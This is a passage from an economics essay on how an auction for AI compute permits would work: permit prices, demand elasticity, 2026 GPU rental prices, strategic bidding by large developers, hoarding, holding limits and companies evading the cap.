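The formula also assumes that suppliers compete. When *E* is 1 and the cap halves use, users will pay $6 in total, however the supplier and the state divide it. A company that controlled the whole supply of chips could raise its price from $3 towards $6, and permits would become nearly worthless even though the cap was still binding. Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI* (2025) counts more than 100 providers of compute for generative AI, so the rental business looks competitive. The companies that sell to those providers may have more power. SemiAnalysis'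 *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that server makers raised their prices in early 2026 by much more than their component costs had risen.

### Cheaper chips and growing demand

If the cap stays the same, cheaper chips make permits more expensive. Suppose again that *E* is 1 and users will pay $6 for the last permitted chip-hour. If the supply cost falls from $3 to $2, users still pay $6, so the permit price rises from $3 to $4. The formula also gives a user price of $6. Without a cap, companies would use 1.5 times as much compute at $2 as at $3, so the same cap is now a third of uncapped use, and the user price is $2 × 3 = $6.

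Copenhagen Economics found that the inflation-adjusted price of GPU processing power had fallen in recent years. Under a fixed and binding cap, the savings from further declines would go to whoever sells the permits, and users would pay as much as before.

Most proposals would let the cap grow, so the price also depends on how fast demand grows relative to the cap. If demand at any given price grows by a factor *G* each year and the cap grows by a factor *C*, the price users pay is multiplied by (*G*/*C*)^(1/*E*) each year. Under Plan A, the cap grows fourfold each year. If demand grows fivefold and *E* is 1, the price users pay rises 25% in the first year, from $6 to $7.50. The permit price rises 50%, from $3 to $4.50, because the supply cost stays at $3. After five years, users pay about $18 and a permit costs about $15.

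Small changes in the cap's growth rate change the permit price a lot. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A as holding growth to one doubling a year, though they may mean growth of the economy rather than of compute. If the cap on compute doubled in a year while demand grew fivefold, the permit price would rise from $3 to $12.

Better software could move the price in either direction. Suppose new methods let each chip-hour do four times as much AI work. Companies then need fewer chip-hours for their existing work, but the work is cheaper, so they want more of it. If *E* is 2, the added demand outweighs the savings in chip-hours, and the price users would pay for the capped compute doubles from $4.24 to $8.49. If *E* is 0.5, the price falls from $12 to $3, which only covers the supply cost, so the permit is worth nothing. In general, a software improvement by a factor *g* multiplies the price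 users pay by *g*^(1−1/*E*) as long as the cap binds.

A fourfold improvement is plausible. *Economic impact of AI*, a research page from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Part of that fall probably comes from cheaper hardware.

### Rental prices in the 2026 shortage

Supply can also fall behind demand without a cap, as it did in 2026. Data centres take a long time to build, so the number of available chips is nearly fixed over a few months. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, said in April that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026.

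Renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its most advanced at the time, cost $4.08 an hour in April 2026, up from $2.75 two months earlier. The Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reports these figures from the data provider Ornn. Older chips also became more expensive to rent. SemiAnalysis surveyed more than 100 buyers and sellers and found that one-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

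By October 2026 the H100 price had risen 60% in a year, according to SemiAnalysis figures in the Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. If it started at $1.70, it reached about $2.72, and most of the increase had come by March.

An H100 that was already running in 2025 cost its owner little more to run a year later, so much of the extra dollar an hour that owners charge is probably scarcity rent. For a chip in constant use, the extra dollar adds up to roughly $8,900 a year. The chip's owner keeps the scarcity rent in a shortage, whereas under an auctioned cap it would go to the state.

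Until late 2025, most of the industry expected H100 rents to fall as the cheaper-to-run Blackwell chips arrived. Rents rose instead, so a regulator forecasting a permit price in summer 2025 would probably have forecast too low.

The quoted prices also understate how scarce compute became. Cloud companies seldom change the price of on-demand chips, which customers rent without a long contract, so the chips sell out when demand rises. SemiAnalysis described customers competing to pay $14 an hour for Blackwell chips on Amazon's spot market, more than three times Ornn's figure. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, raised prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. By October, cloud companies were often demanding as much as 30% upfront.

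AI companies rationed compute among their own users and products. Anthropic limited how much customers could use Claude during peak hours, and OpenAI dropped its video app Sora, partly to free compute for other products. In a permit auction, much of the scarcity hidden by this rationing would show up in the price, so permit prices could rise more sharply than rental prices did.

The comparison with a cap is limited because high rents encourage companies to build data centres, and the new supply eventually brings rents down. Under a cap, the supply of permits would grow only if the regulator chose to issue more, however high the price rose.

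### How elastic is demand for compute?

Economists do not seem to have measured the elasticity of demand for AI compute. The 2026 prices cannot be used to estimate it, because demand was growing at the same time. Between October 2025 and late March 2026, the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) passing through OpenAI's service for software developers rose from 6 billion to 15 billion a minute. H100 rents rose by 38% over roughly the same months. Comparing the two figures directly would wrongly suggest that higher prices make people use more compute. To measure elasticity, a researcher would need a change in supply that did not coincide with a shift in demand.

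SemiAnalysis calls demand "relatively inelastic (for now)". It argues that AI tools return 5 to 10 times what they cost, so prices could rise a long way before customers cut back. The firm helps arrange chip rentals, and its judgement rests partly on its own experience of using AI.

Another mistake in the argument is using average returns, when returns on the least valuable use set the permit price. With a constant elasticity above 1, the total value of compute to its users is *E*/(*E* − 1) times what they pay for it. If that value is 5 times what they pay, the elasticity is 1.25, and if it is 10 times, the elasticity is about 1.11. Halving compute use would then produce a permit price of $2.22 or $2.60, respectively. Average returns can therefore be very high even when demand is slightly elastic.

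Existing economic models do not settle the question. Bornstein and Bedi assume a relationship between compute and performance that always gives an elasticity below 1, and the numbers in the earlier example of their model give 0.5. An elasticity of 0.5 would mean a $9 permit, but they chose the relationship for a theoretical model and did not estimate it from companies' purchases. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how investment in compute could automate the economy. It calculates what a planner would choose to maximise consumption, and it leaves modelling the market for compute to later work, so a regulator cannot use it to predict how buyers would respond to a permit price.

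A model by the economist Pascual Restrepo suggests that demand could become more elastic in the distant future. In the model, once AI can do all the work that holds back growth, output rises in proportion to compute and labour. An extra chip then adds the same amount of output however many chips already exist. If that amount is worth *v* an hour, a permit costs *v* − *r* whether the cap is loose or tight. But this result applies once compute has expanded enough to automate that work, which a cap might prevent or delay.

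Demand is probably least elastic just after a cap takes effect, because companies have customers to serve and need time to switch to smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) at once if they used frontier models, but billions if they used efficient open ones. Agents using the efficient models would be less capable, but they might be good enough for many tasks. If a large cap is introduced suddenly, a regulator would be wiser to plan for the $9 permit than for the $1.24 one.

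### From an hourly price to the price of a chip permit

At $3 an hour, permits for a chip in constant use would cost $26,280 a year (3 × 24 × 365), or $18,396 if the chip were idle 30% of the time. Bornstein and Bedi value an H100 at $30,000, so a year of permits for constant use would cost almost as much as the chip.

A permit to build a chip, as in Plan A, would usually cost more than this because it covers the chip's whole working life. Suppose the chip lasts five years and the buyer could otherwise earn 10% a year on its money. The right to build the chip is then worth about $99,600 today if the buyer expects the hourly permit price to stay at $3, about $58,800 if it expects that price to fall 30% a year, and about $143,200 if it expects a rise of 20% a year. The buyer would also pay less if it thought a later government might abolish the cap.

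Bidders would therefore need long-range forecasts of the price of compute, which the market has only begun to provide. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April on a "GPU Forward Curve" from the company Silicon Data, which uses rental data to estimate future prices. For example, if a one-year contract costs $2.40 an hour and a two-year contract costs $2.20 an hour, the implied price for the second year is $2.00 an hour, ignoring interest.

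That gives the rental price, but bidders would still have to subtract the supply cost. SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model* calculates this cost from the price of servers, electricity, data-centre space and capital. The subtraction is simple for one chip in one year, but over five years an error in either forecast could easily be as large as the permit price.

### Plan A's $200,000 robot permit

In Plan A's scenario for 2032, the United States caps compute at 5 billion H100-equivalents and robots at 80 million. A robot permit costs about $200,000, but the passage that sets these caps gives no price for a compute permit.

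One reviewer who endorses most of the plan thought $200,000 was lower than its assumptions implied, but did not offer a calculation. Roughly, if a robot lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, a $200,000 permit breaks even if the robot earns about $53,000 a year above the cost of building and running it. A robot working 6,000 hours a year would have to earn about $9 an hour above those costs. That is far below the average American wage of more than $35 an hour, so the reviewer seems to be right about robots that could replace a typical worker.

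Two features of the scenario weaken this conclusion. First, it has growth of 50% or more in 2032, and investors with such good opportunities elsewhere would demand a much higher return. At a 50% return, the robot would have to clear about $19 an hour to justify the same $200,000. Second, its 80 million robots, each working 6,000 hours a year, would supply 480 billion hours of labour annually, compared with roughly 290 billion from all American workers today. This would probably push down the value of an hour's physical work, unless the economy found much more for the robots to do.

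The price also depends on whether manufacturers could reach the cap. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that the supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gear, currently limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times current output, which implies that current output is around 17,000. If the American cap rose fourfold to 80 million in 2032, reaching it would take 60 million new robots that year. To make that many humanoids, manufacturers would have to double production about every six months from 2026. Epoch AI's most comparable historical cases suggest doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for mature types. At the slower rates, the cap would not bind in 2032 and the permits would be worth nothing. The $200,000 price depends on the scenario's assumption that AI will speed up manufacturing.

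The plan's Citizen's Dividend gives a rough idea of what compute permits might cost. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, most of the fees from compute and robot permits would fund a $45,000 payment to every American adult in 2032. For about 270 million adults, that is roughly $12 trillion. Selling 60 million new robot permits at $200,000 each would also raise $12 trillion, so robot permits alone could fund the dividend.

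If the dividend takes more than half of all fees, the total must be less than about $24 trillion, with at most about $12 trillion coming from compute. Spread over 3.75 billion new H100-equivalents (three-quarters of the 5 billion cap), that is at most about $3,300 per chip. Even if the permit covered only one year of constant use, it would add less than 40 cents an hour to the cost of running the chip. The estimate assumes that the caps count the total stock of machines and that companies buy each permit once.

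A permit price of $3 an hour would be impossible with 5 billion chips in constant use. The permits would cost $131 trillion a year, more than four times the output of the US economy in 2025. Unless the economy had grown enormously, the last of those chips would have to be worth far less than a chip is today.

Windfall Trust reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts data-centre permits alone could pay for such an expansion of the welfare state. The plan's creators argue in a companion essay that their scheme would capture a large share of the gains from AI. The dividend could grow as planned even if permit prices fell. The payment rises to $1 million by 2035, about 22 times its 2032 level, while fourfold annual growth would make the caps 64 times larger. If the same share of fees went to the dividend each year, the average permit in 2035 would cost about a third of its 2032 price.

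## What changes when a few large developers buy most of the permits?

A small bidder has to accept the permit price. A developer that wants a quarter of all the permits knows that its bids help set the price, and it can profit by keeping that price down.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Sales of new chips, which matter more for a permit to build, are also concentrated among a few buyers. Nvidia's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to company disclosures cited by Epoch AI.

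The use of AI compute is more spread out than its ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with access to the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's total.

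How concentrated the auction is depends partly on whether the regulator requires chip owners or chip users to hand over permits. If owners must, five companies would account for most of the demand. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so its share of the market would be more than four times that of the largest buyer in Cramton and Kerr's carbon auction. If users must, the auction would have more bidders of moderate size, though this might not last. Epoch AI calculates that if two developers who together had 20% of the world's compute quadrupled their supply each year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years.

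### Giving up one permit to make the others cheaper

In the eight-bidder auction, the highest losing bid set the price, and a developer that wanted one permit could do no better than bid its true value. Now suppose one large developer wants three permits, which are worth 100, 60 and 50 million dollars to it. Five small developers want one permit each. They value it at 90, 70, 40, 30 and 20 million dollars, and they bid those amounts. The regulator again sells five permits.

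| Pricing rule | Large developer's bids | Price | Permits it wins | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest losing bid | 100, 60, 50 (truthful) | 40 | 3 | 90 |
| Highest losing bid | 100, 60 | 30 | 2 | 100 |
| Qth-highest bid | 100, 60, 50 (truthful) | 50 | 3 | 60 |
| Qth-highest bid | 100, 60, 41 | 41 | 3 | 87 |
| Qth-highest bid | 100, 60 | 40 | 2 | 80 |

Under the highest-losing-bid rule, the large developer earns more by leaving out its third bid. It gives up a profit of 10 on the third permit (50 − 40) but pays 10 less for each of the other two. Economists call this demand reduction. The regulator's revenue falls from 200 to 150, and a permit worth 50 to the large developer goes to a small one that values it at 40.

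Under the Qth-highest-bid rule, the large developer does better to keep its third bid but shade it to just above 40, which earns it almost 90. The permits then still go to the developers that value them most, and only the regulator loses, because it collects less revenue. But the large developer will take bigger risks in shading than a small bidder would, because it buys three permits and so saves three dollars for each dollar off the price.

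The temptation grows with the developer's share of the market. Suppose it buys a share *s* of the permits, the other bidders are truthful, and their demand for compute has elasticity *E*. If the large developer buys one chip-hour less, the others must be induced by a lower price to use one more. The total price *p* that users pay for a chip-hour has to fall by *p*/(*E* × *D*), where *D* is the number of chip-hours the others use. The large developer saves that amount on everything it buys, so it stops buying when the next chip-hour is still worth more to it than *p*, by

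*p* × *s* / (*E* × (1 − *s*))

Suppose *p* is $6, of which $3 is the permit price, and the elasticity *E* is 1. A developer with a quarter of the permits stops buying when the next permit is worth $5 to it, and leaves that permit to a buyer who values it at about $3. For a developer with 5.6% of the permits, the gap between value and price is only about 36 cents. An elasticity of 0.5 would double both gaps.

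Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) proved in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* that the problem is general. In their main model, each bidder values every unit equally up to some limit. Every equilibrium of a uniform-price auction then gives some units to bidders who value them less than another bidder who wanted them, except in special cases, such as when all bidders have the same limit and the supply is an exact multiple of it.

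Permits may not go to the developers that value them most, because some bidders shade their bids more than others, meaning they bid further below what a permit is worth to them. If everyone shaded by the same rule, the highest bids would still come from the bidders with the highest values. But when all winners pay the same price, a bidder has no reason to shade its bid for the first permit and more reason to shade each later one, because each later bid could raise the price of all the permits it has already won. A large developer's bid for its hundredth permit can therefore fall below a small developer's bid for its first, even if the large developer values the permit more.

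### Prices near zero without an agreement

Several large bidders can push the price down much further. Suppose two developers each want up to ten permits, every permit is worth 100 to either of them, and the regulator sells ten under the highest-losing-bid rule. If both bid 100 for all ten, the price is 100. If each instead bids 100 for five permits and zero for the rest, the highest losing bid is zero, so each gets five permits free and makes a profit of 500.

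Neither developer can gain by going after a sixth permit. To win it, a developer would have to outbid one of its rival's bids of 100, and that losing bid would then set the price for all six, cutting the developer's profit from 500 to zero. As long as neither tries, the high bids don't set the price, so they deter competition at no cost to the bidders. The two developers can reach this outcome without communicating.

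The same bids would not keep the price low under the Qth-highest-bid rule, because the lowest winning bid sets the price and that bid is 100. If a developer lowered its last winning bid to bring down the price, its rival could take that permit cheaply. The rule that encourages small bidders to bid honestly is therefore the easier of the two to manipulate when there are few bidders.

The economist Robert Wilson first observed in 1979 that uniform-price auctions can have many equilibria, including some in which bidders understate their demand. He studied share auctions, in which bidders buy fractions of a good that is worth the same to all of them. Kerry Back and Jaime Zender showed in 1993, also for share auctions, that uniform pricing can raise less revenue than pay-as-bid pricing. *Bidding Behavior in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2016) credits these two papers with the first proofs that understating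 demand, known as demand reduction, can be an equilibrium.

Ausubel and colleagues show that bidders don't need to know each other's values. In their simplest example, two bidders compete for two units. Each places the same value *v* on both units, and the other bidder knows only that *v* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium, each bids its true value for the first unit and zero for the second.

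If a bidder raises its second bid from *b* to *b* + 1, it has about a 1% chance of winning the second unit as a result, for an extra profit of about *v* − *b*. But there is roughly a (100 − *b*)% chance that the rival's value is higher than the second bid. In that case the second bid loses and sets the price, so the bidder pays 1 more for its first unit. The expected gain is (*v* − *b*)/100 and the expected cost is (100 − *b*)/100, so raising the bid lowers the bidder's expected profit whenever *v* is below 100.

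The seller then earns nothing. On average, the units are worth a total of 100 to their buyers, compared with 133 if both went to the bidder with the higher value. The auction also has an equilibrium in which both bidders bid their true values, which raises 67 on average. But if each bidder values the second unit less than the first, as most developers probably would with permits, truthful bidding is no longer an equilibrium. The zero-revenue outcome is then the only equilibrium in which both bidders use the same strategy and bid more when their values are higher.

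### Demand reduction in practice

Real bidders hold back, although they rarely push the price to zero. Ausubel and colleagues cite experiments by Kagel and Levin, who found substantial demand reduction with both sealed and open bids, so an ascending clock would not prevent it. List and Lucking-Reiley found it in sales with two bidders and two units. In later sports card auctions with more bidders, the effect was smaller but persisted. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) also found that adding bidders or units significantly lessened demand reduction. A compute auction would have many units but might have few bidders.

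A few bidders can buy much of what is sold in a large auction, even when hundreds of companies are allowed to bid. Ausubel and colleagues report that the five largest bidders in US Treasury auctions typically bought nearly half of the debt on offer. The same incentive can arise even if the seller doesn't announce a uniform price. In a July 1994 auction of US radio licences, bidding on many licences at once brought the prices of similar ones within 0.3% of their average, and three bidders bought the five most desirable licences for exactly $80 million per licence. A bidder who wanted two of those licences would have known that competing for the second could raise the price of the first.

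Governments have disagreed about whether to use pay-as-bid pricing. British electricity auctions switched from a uniform price to pay-as-bid in 2000. The US Treasury switched from pay-as-bid to a uniform price in November 1998, after a six-year experiment with inconclusive results. According to Ausubel and colleagues, the Treasury seems to have relied partly on a theorem about single items that does not hold when bidders want several. A study of Turkish data by Hortaçsu and McAdams found that pay-as-bid had raised more than a uniform price would have, but the estimated difference in expected revenue was too uncertain to rule out zero.

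Theory does not settle which format raises more either. When one bidder's values range from 0 to 67 and the other's from 0 to 133, pay-as-bid raises 61 on average, compared with 56 in the truthful equilibrium of the uniform-price auction. When the ranges are 0 to 80 and 40 to 80, pay-as-bid raises 62, compared with 73. Pay-as-bid tends to raise more when bidders are alike, which OpenAI and a university laboratory are not. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) also note that equilibrium bids in auctions of several units are usually too hard to calculate. A regulator should therefore expect developers to bid less than the permits are worth to them, but should not expect a formula to predict how much less.

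### The Vickrey auction

In a Vickrey auction, each winner pays the value of the rival bids that would have won without it. A bidder's own losing bids don't affect what it pays, so it has no incentive to understate its demand, even when it wants several permits.

In the example with one large developer, that developer wins three permits when everyone bids truthfully. Without it, those permits would go to the small developers who value them at 40, 30 and 20, so it pays 90. Its profit is 120, more than it could make by holding back under either uniform price. Each of the two small winners displaces only the bid of 40, so each pays 40. The regulator collects 170, less than the 200 it would get from truthful bids at a uniform price but more than the 150 it gets once the large developer drops its third bid.

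Regulators seldom use the method. Ausubel and colleagues cite a survey of how 48 countries sell government debt, in which 24 used pay-as-bid, nine used a uniform price, nine used both and only six used anything else.

One reason, as the example suggests, is that a minister would struggle to defend the prices. The largest company pays an average of 30 per permit, while small developers pay 40 for the same thing. A bulk discount for the largest developers would be hard to justify even if the alternative was a uniform price that those developers had pushed down. The auction also produces no single price for companies to use when they plan investments or trade permits afterwards. And bidders have to tell the government what every permit is worth to them, which they may hesitate to do if it could later raise their fees.

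### Training runs that need a block of permits

A developer may need a minimum number of permits for a training run, whereas the analysis so far has assumed that it can always make some use of one more. At one million chip-hours per permit, the run of 10²⁷ FLOP described earlier needs about 700 permits, so a developer that wins only 400 cannot carry it out as planned.

An auction can have no clearing price if a large developer needs a whole block of permits or none. In an auction of three permits, for example, developer X needs all three for one training run, which is worth 150 to it, and has no use for one or two. Developers Y and Z want one permit each, worth 60. At any price below 50 per permit, all three developers want to buy, so demand is five. Above 50, X drops out and demand is at most two. At exactly 50, X is indifferent between three permits and none, so demand is either five or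 two. There is therefore no price at which demand equals the three permits available.

Giving X all three permits is best, since its run is worth 150 and Y and Z together could get only 120 from two. An ordinary auction cannot do this if everyone bids what the permits are worth to them. If X bids 50 for each permit, the top three bids are 60, 60 and 50, and X pays 50 for a single permit it cannot use. To be sure of winning all three, X would have to bid more than 60 for each, and it might pay up to 180 for a run worth 150. A cautious X therefore stays out, so Y and Z get their permits and the third goes unused.

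The problem is often milder than this. A developer that falls short can train a smaller model, buy permits from others or postpone part of the run. The mismatch is also small if each block is a small share of the market. With 10,000 permits on sale, a block of 700 is 7% of the cap, which is noticeable but far less than two-thirds or all of it.

Package bids address the problem by letting X bid 150 for three permits together and nothing for fewer. The auctioneer then accepts the combination of bids with the highest total. Finding that combination can take an enormous amount of computation when the items differ, because 30 different licences make more than a billion possible packages. Compute permits are identical, so a package is only a number of permits. With ten bidders and 10,000 permits, a computer could find the best combination in about a billion simple steps, which takes seconds.

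Pricing is harder. If X pays its bid, it has the usual reason to bid less than the permits are worth to it. If it instead pays the total of the bids it displaced, as in a Vickrey auction, it pays 120, or 40 per permit. Y and Z then lose, although each offered 60 for one permit. The auctioneer can explain this, but the losers will probably still feel cheated.

Vickrey pricing also becomes easy to manipulate once bidders can submit packages. Suppose Y and Z secretly agree to bid 150 each, which beats X because their bids total 300. Without Y, the winning bids from the others would have totaled at most 150. With Y, the others' total is still 150, from Z's bid. Y therefore appears to have displaced nothing and pays nothing. The same is true of Z, so both get their permits free, and X's more valuable training run doesn't happen.

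When winners pay their own bids, small bidders can also lose because each hopes the others will bid more. Suppose the permits were worth 80 each to Y and Z, so that together they should beat X. If both bid only 70, X wins with 150 against 140. Large developers could exploit this by bidding only for big blocks, even when smaller ones would do. A regulator that allows package bids might therefore limit the size of a package to what a training run plausibly needs.

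### Buying permits to keep them from rivals

Demand reduction makes large developers buy too few permits, but they may also have a reason to buy too many. Suppose one developer has a market to itself and earns 200 from it. A rival needs a permit to enter, and if it enters, competition reduces each developer's earnings to 70. The rival would pay up to 70 for the permit. The incumbent would pay up to 130, the amount it would lose if the rival entered, so it wins the auction and leaves the permit unused.

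An auction is supposed to give permits to whoever can make the best use of them. Here the winning bid measures the profit from having no competitor, and most of that profit comes from customers paying higher prices. Leaving the permit idle also makes the cap tighter in practice than the government intended.

Hoarding costs more when a rival can buy from a large supply. In the earlier example, the cap is 10,000 permits of one million chip-hours each, the elasticity is 1, and permits cost $3 per chip-hour on top of a supply cost of $3. Suppose an incumbent that uses 2,500 permits wants to shut out a rival that would pay up to $5 per chip-hour for permits. To raise the permit price from $3 to $5, the incumbent has to reduce the others' use from 7,500 permits to 5,625. It must buy 1,875 permits it does not need, for about $9.4 billion, and pay $2 more per chip-hour for the 2,500 it does need,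 which adds $5 billion. If permits last a year, it would have to spend that $14.4 billion every year. Other established developers would also benefit from the reduced competition, without paying for the unused permits.

Hoarding is most likely where the supply of permits is small and the permits last a long time. A small, separate quota for the largest training runs would be easier to corner than a general cap, and a permit to build a chip has to be bought only once.

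A company can also hoard permits to resell them at a high price. As the deadline for handing in permits approaches, developers without enough permits must buy more or pay the penalty. If one company holds most of the spare permits by then, it can charge almost as much as the penalty.

### Limits on buying and holding

Carbon markets guard against such behaviour by limiting how much any one company may buy or hold. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market run by eleven eastern US states, sells allowances in sealed-bid auctions at a uniform price, normally the highest losing bid. Nobody may bid for more than 25% of the initial offering, according to RGGI, Inc.'s *Auction Notice for CO2 Allowance Auction 73* (2026). In the September 2026 auction of about 27.4 million allowances, the limit was roughly 6.8 million.

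A company could get round the limit by bidding through subsidiaries, so associated companies share one limit. RGGI counts two bidders as associated if, for example, one holds more than 20% of the other's shares or votes. Bidders must also report agreements to finance each other, bid together or share confidential information about the auction.

California also limits how many allowances a company may keep. The limit for 2026 is 9,452,000, according to the California Air Resources Board (CARB). That is about 3% of the year's combined budget of 303 million allowances for California and Québec, which run a joint market. The limit falls each year with the budget, and CARB's staff estimate that this makes companies at or near the limit return an average of 14 million allowances a year to the market. Under CARB's *Auction Requirements* (2024), related companies must share a single holding limit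 and a single purchase limit.

CARB also bans companies from holding allowances on another's behalf. In January 2026 its staff proposed treating companies that use the same trading adviser as a single group. The staff expected the new grouping rules to release about 23 million allowances, a rough sign of how many may be held by companies that look separate but could act together.

A compute regulator could not simply copy these numbers, because a holding limit of 3% would be far below what OpenAI needs for its own use. California partly avoids this problem by letting CARB place allowances won at auction in an account reserved for compliance when they would take a company over its limit. A compute scheme could similarly limit only the permits a developer holds beyond its expected use.

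The ban on holding permits for others would be harder to apply to compute. Anthropic runs its models on chips that belong to Google and Amazon, so those companies might naturally hold permits on its behalf, although Google also competes with Anthropic. The regulator would have to decide whether such permits count towards the cloud company's limit, the developer's or both, and its decision would change how many permits each company could bid for.

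Purchase limits can also weaken competition if the regulator sets them badly. Suppose four companies want as many permits as they can get, nobody else bids, and each may buy at most 25%. Their combined demand can't exceed the supply, so each can get its quarter for nothing. Every permit is contested only if the other bidders' limits add up to at least the whole supply, whichever company is left out. Ausubel and colleagues build this condition into their model. With a 25% limit, it requires at least five serious bidders. Even then, by the earlier calculation, the limit would stop a developer from buying permits worth $5 to it, and they would go to bidders who value them at $3.

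### What resale repairs

If developers can trade permits after the auction, they can correct some of its mistakes. In the example with one large developer, demand reduction left a small developer with a permit that it values at 40 and the large developer values at 50. The large developer could buy the permit afterwards for 45, and both would gain 5. But this would bring the large developer's total profit to 105, so the chance to buy later makes demand reduction even more attractive. The state also doesn't get back the revenue it lost.

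Other bidders may anticipate the sale. The small developer that values a permit at 30 would pay 40 for one it expects to resell at 45. If it bids that much, the auction price rises and the large developer saves less. Traders with no use for compute could do the same, which is an argument for letting them take part. One drawback of a strict holding limit on traders is that it also protects large buyers from competition.

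Even simple trades can fail when neither side knows what the permit is worth to the other. The small developer might ask for 55 because it thinks the large one is desperate, and lose the sale. Assembling a block of permits is harder. If Y and Z already have their permits and the unsold third permit is free, X can offer Y and Z up to 150 between them. They value their permits at 120 in total, so a deal is possible. But both know that X needs both permits for its run, and if each holds out for 80, the total is 160 and X gives up.

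Resale does not fix hoarding, because the incumbent that would pay up to 130 to keep out a rival will refuse the 70 the rival can offer. To get that permit used, the regulator would need a strict holding limit or a rule that makes companies offer unused permits for sale to anyone.

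## When does evading the cap pay better than buying a permit?

A developer that wants compute under a cap can buy a permit, go without, or use the compute unlawfully and risk being caught. The economist Gary Becker analysed lawbreaking like any other economic choice in *Crime and Punishment* (1974). In his model, a person breaks the law if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. Lawbreakers have the same basic motives as everyone else, but their costs and benefits differ.

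For a developer that cares only about average profit, the expected cost of evasion is

*e* = *d* × *F* + *c*

where *d* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty and *c* is the cost of concealment, such as renting a second building or paying staff to keep quiet. A developer that can buy a permit will evade if the price is higher than *e*. A developer that has been priced out will evade if the compute is worth more to it than *e*. The cap therefore holds only if *e* is at least as high as the highest value left without a permit.

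### Tightening the cap without raising the penalty

The eight developers in the earlier example value one unit of compute at 100, 90, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 million dollars. If evaders have a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty is 500 and concealment costs 5, then *e* is 0.1 × 500 + 5 = 55. The table shows what happens under the highest-losing-bid rule as the regulator sells fewer permits.

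| Permits sold (Q) | Highest value left out | Price | Developers evading | Units used | Penalty needed to hold the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 350 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 4 | 450 |
| 3 | 60 | 55 | 1 | 4 | 550 |
| 2 | 70 | 55 | 2 | 4 | 650 |

With five permits, nobody evades the cap. The winners pay 40 for a permit, which is less than the 55 it costs to evade. The three losers value compute at 40 or less, so evading would lose them money.

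With three permits, the price would be 60 if evasion were impossible. But evading costs 55, so no developer will pay more than that for a permit. Four developers value compute at more than 55, so three buy permits, one evades, and together they use four units. The regulator has to draw lots or use some other rule to choose among the four equal bids.

With two permits, the same four developers still use four units, so the tighter cap has only replaced a permit with evasion. The state may not lose revenue, because two permits at 55 and two evaders paying an average of 50 each in fines bring in 210, compared with 200 from four permits at 50. But half of the compute is now hidden from the regulator, and the evaders waste 10 hiding it.

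The regulator needs a penalty of 550 to hold the cap at three permits and 650 to hold it at two. It could instead keep the penalty at 500 and raise the chance of detection to 11% for three permits or 13% for two.

The example assumes that a developer keeps its earnings from the compute even if it is caught. If the regulator took those earnings as well as the fine, the developer that values compute at 60 would keep 54 on average, less than the 55 it costs to evade. A penalty of 500 would then be enough to enforce the cap of three.

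The same thing happens in a larger market. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5 and a supply cost of $3, halving compute use required a permit price of $9 per chip-hour. If evasion costs $4, permits sell for $4 and users pay $7. Total use falls to about 65% of its uncapped level instead of 50%, and almost a quarter of the compute in use has no permit. If the regulator tightens the cap to 25%, total use stays at 65% and the share without a permit rises to about 62%.

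In some markets this leakage has an advantage. Montero (1999), in *Prices vs. quantities with incomplete enforcement*, found that when costs and benefits are uncertain, imperfect enforcement strengthens the case for tradable quotas over taxes. This is probably because evasion makes the quota less rigid. If permits turn out to be far more valuable than expected, some companies evade the cap instead of buying them, which limits the price. This flexibility is less attractive for a cap meant to restrain dangerous AI, because nobody is checking the extra compute.

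### What a low auction price can mean

A permit is worth no more to a developer than the cost of doing without it. A developer's best bid under the highest-losing-bid rule is therefore its value for the compute or *e*, whichever is lower. When *e* is 55, the eight bids are 55, 55, 55, 55, 50, 40, 30 and 20.

Now suppose the chance of detection falls to 2%, so *e* is 15. All eight developers bid 15, and the price is 15 whether the regulator sells one permit or seven. All eight are using compute, but a minister who saw this price might conclude that they had lost interest in it.

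Christoph's goal of making compliance cheaper than evasion is a poor test of enforcement, because the auction price falls until a permit costs no more than evading. The regulator should instead check whether companies without permits are going without compute.

Many bids at almost the same price suggest that developers are comparing the price of a permit to a cost of evasion that they all share, since the compute itself is unlikely to be worth the same amount to all of them. If the regulator offers fewer permits and the price doesn't rise, weak enforcement is a likely explanation.

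These clues are harder to read if some developers can hide compute more easily than others. Suppose the regulator sells three permits and only the developer that values compute at 100 can evade, at a cost of 25. It therefore bids only 25 and loses. The permits go to the developers with values of 90, 70 and 60, and the price is 50 instead of 60. The bids look like ordinary demand from honest companies, even though four units of compute are in use and only three have permits.

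### How evasion changes the price for everyone else

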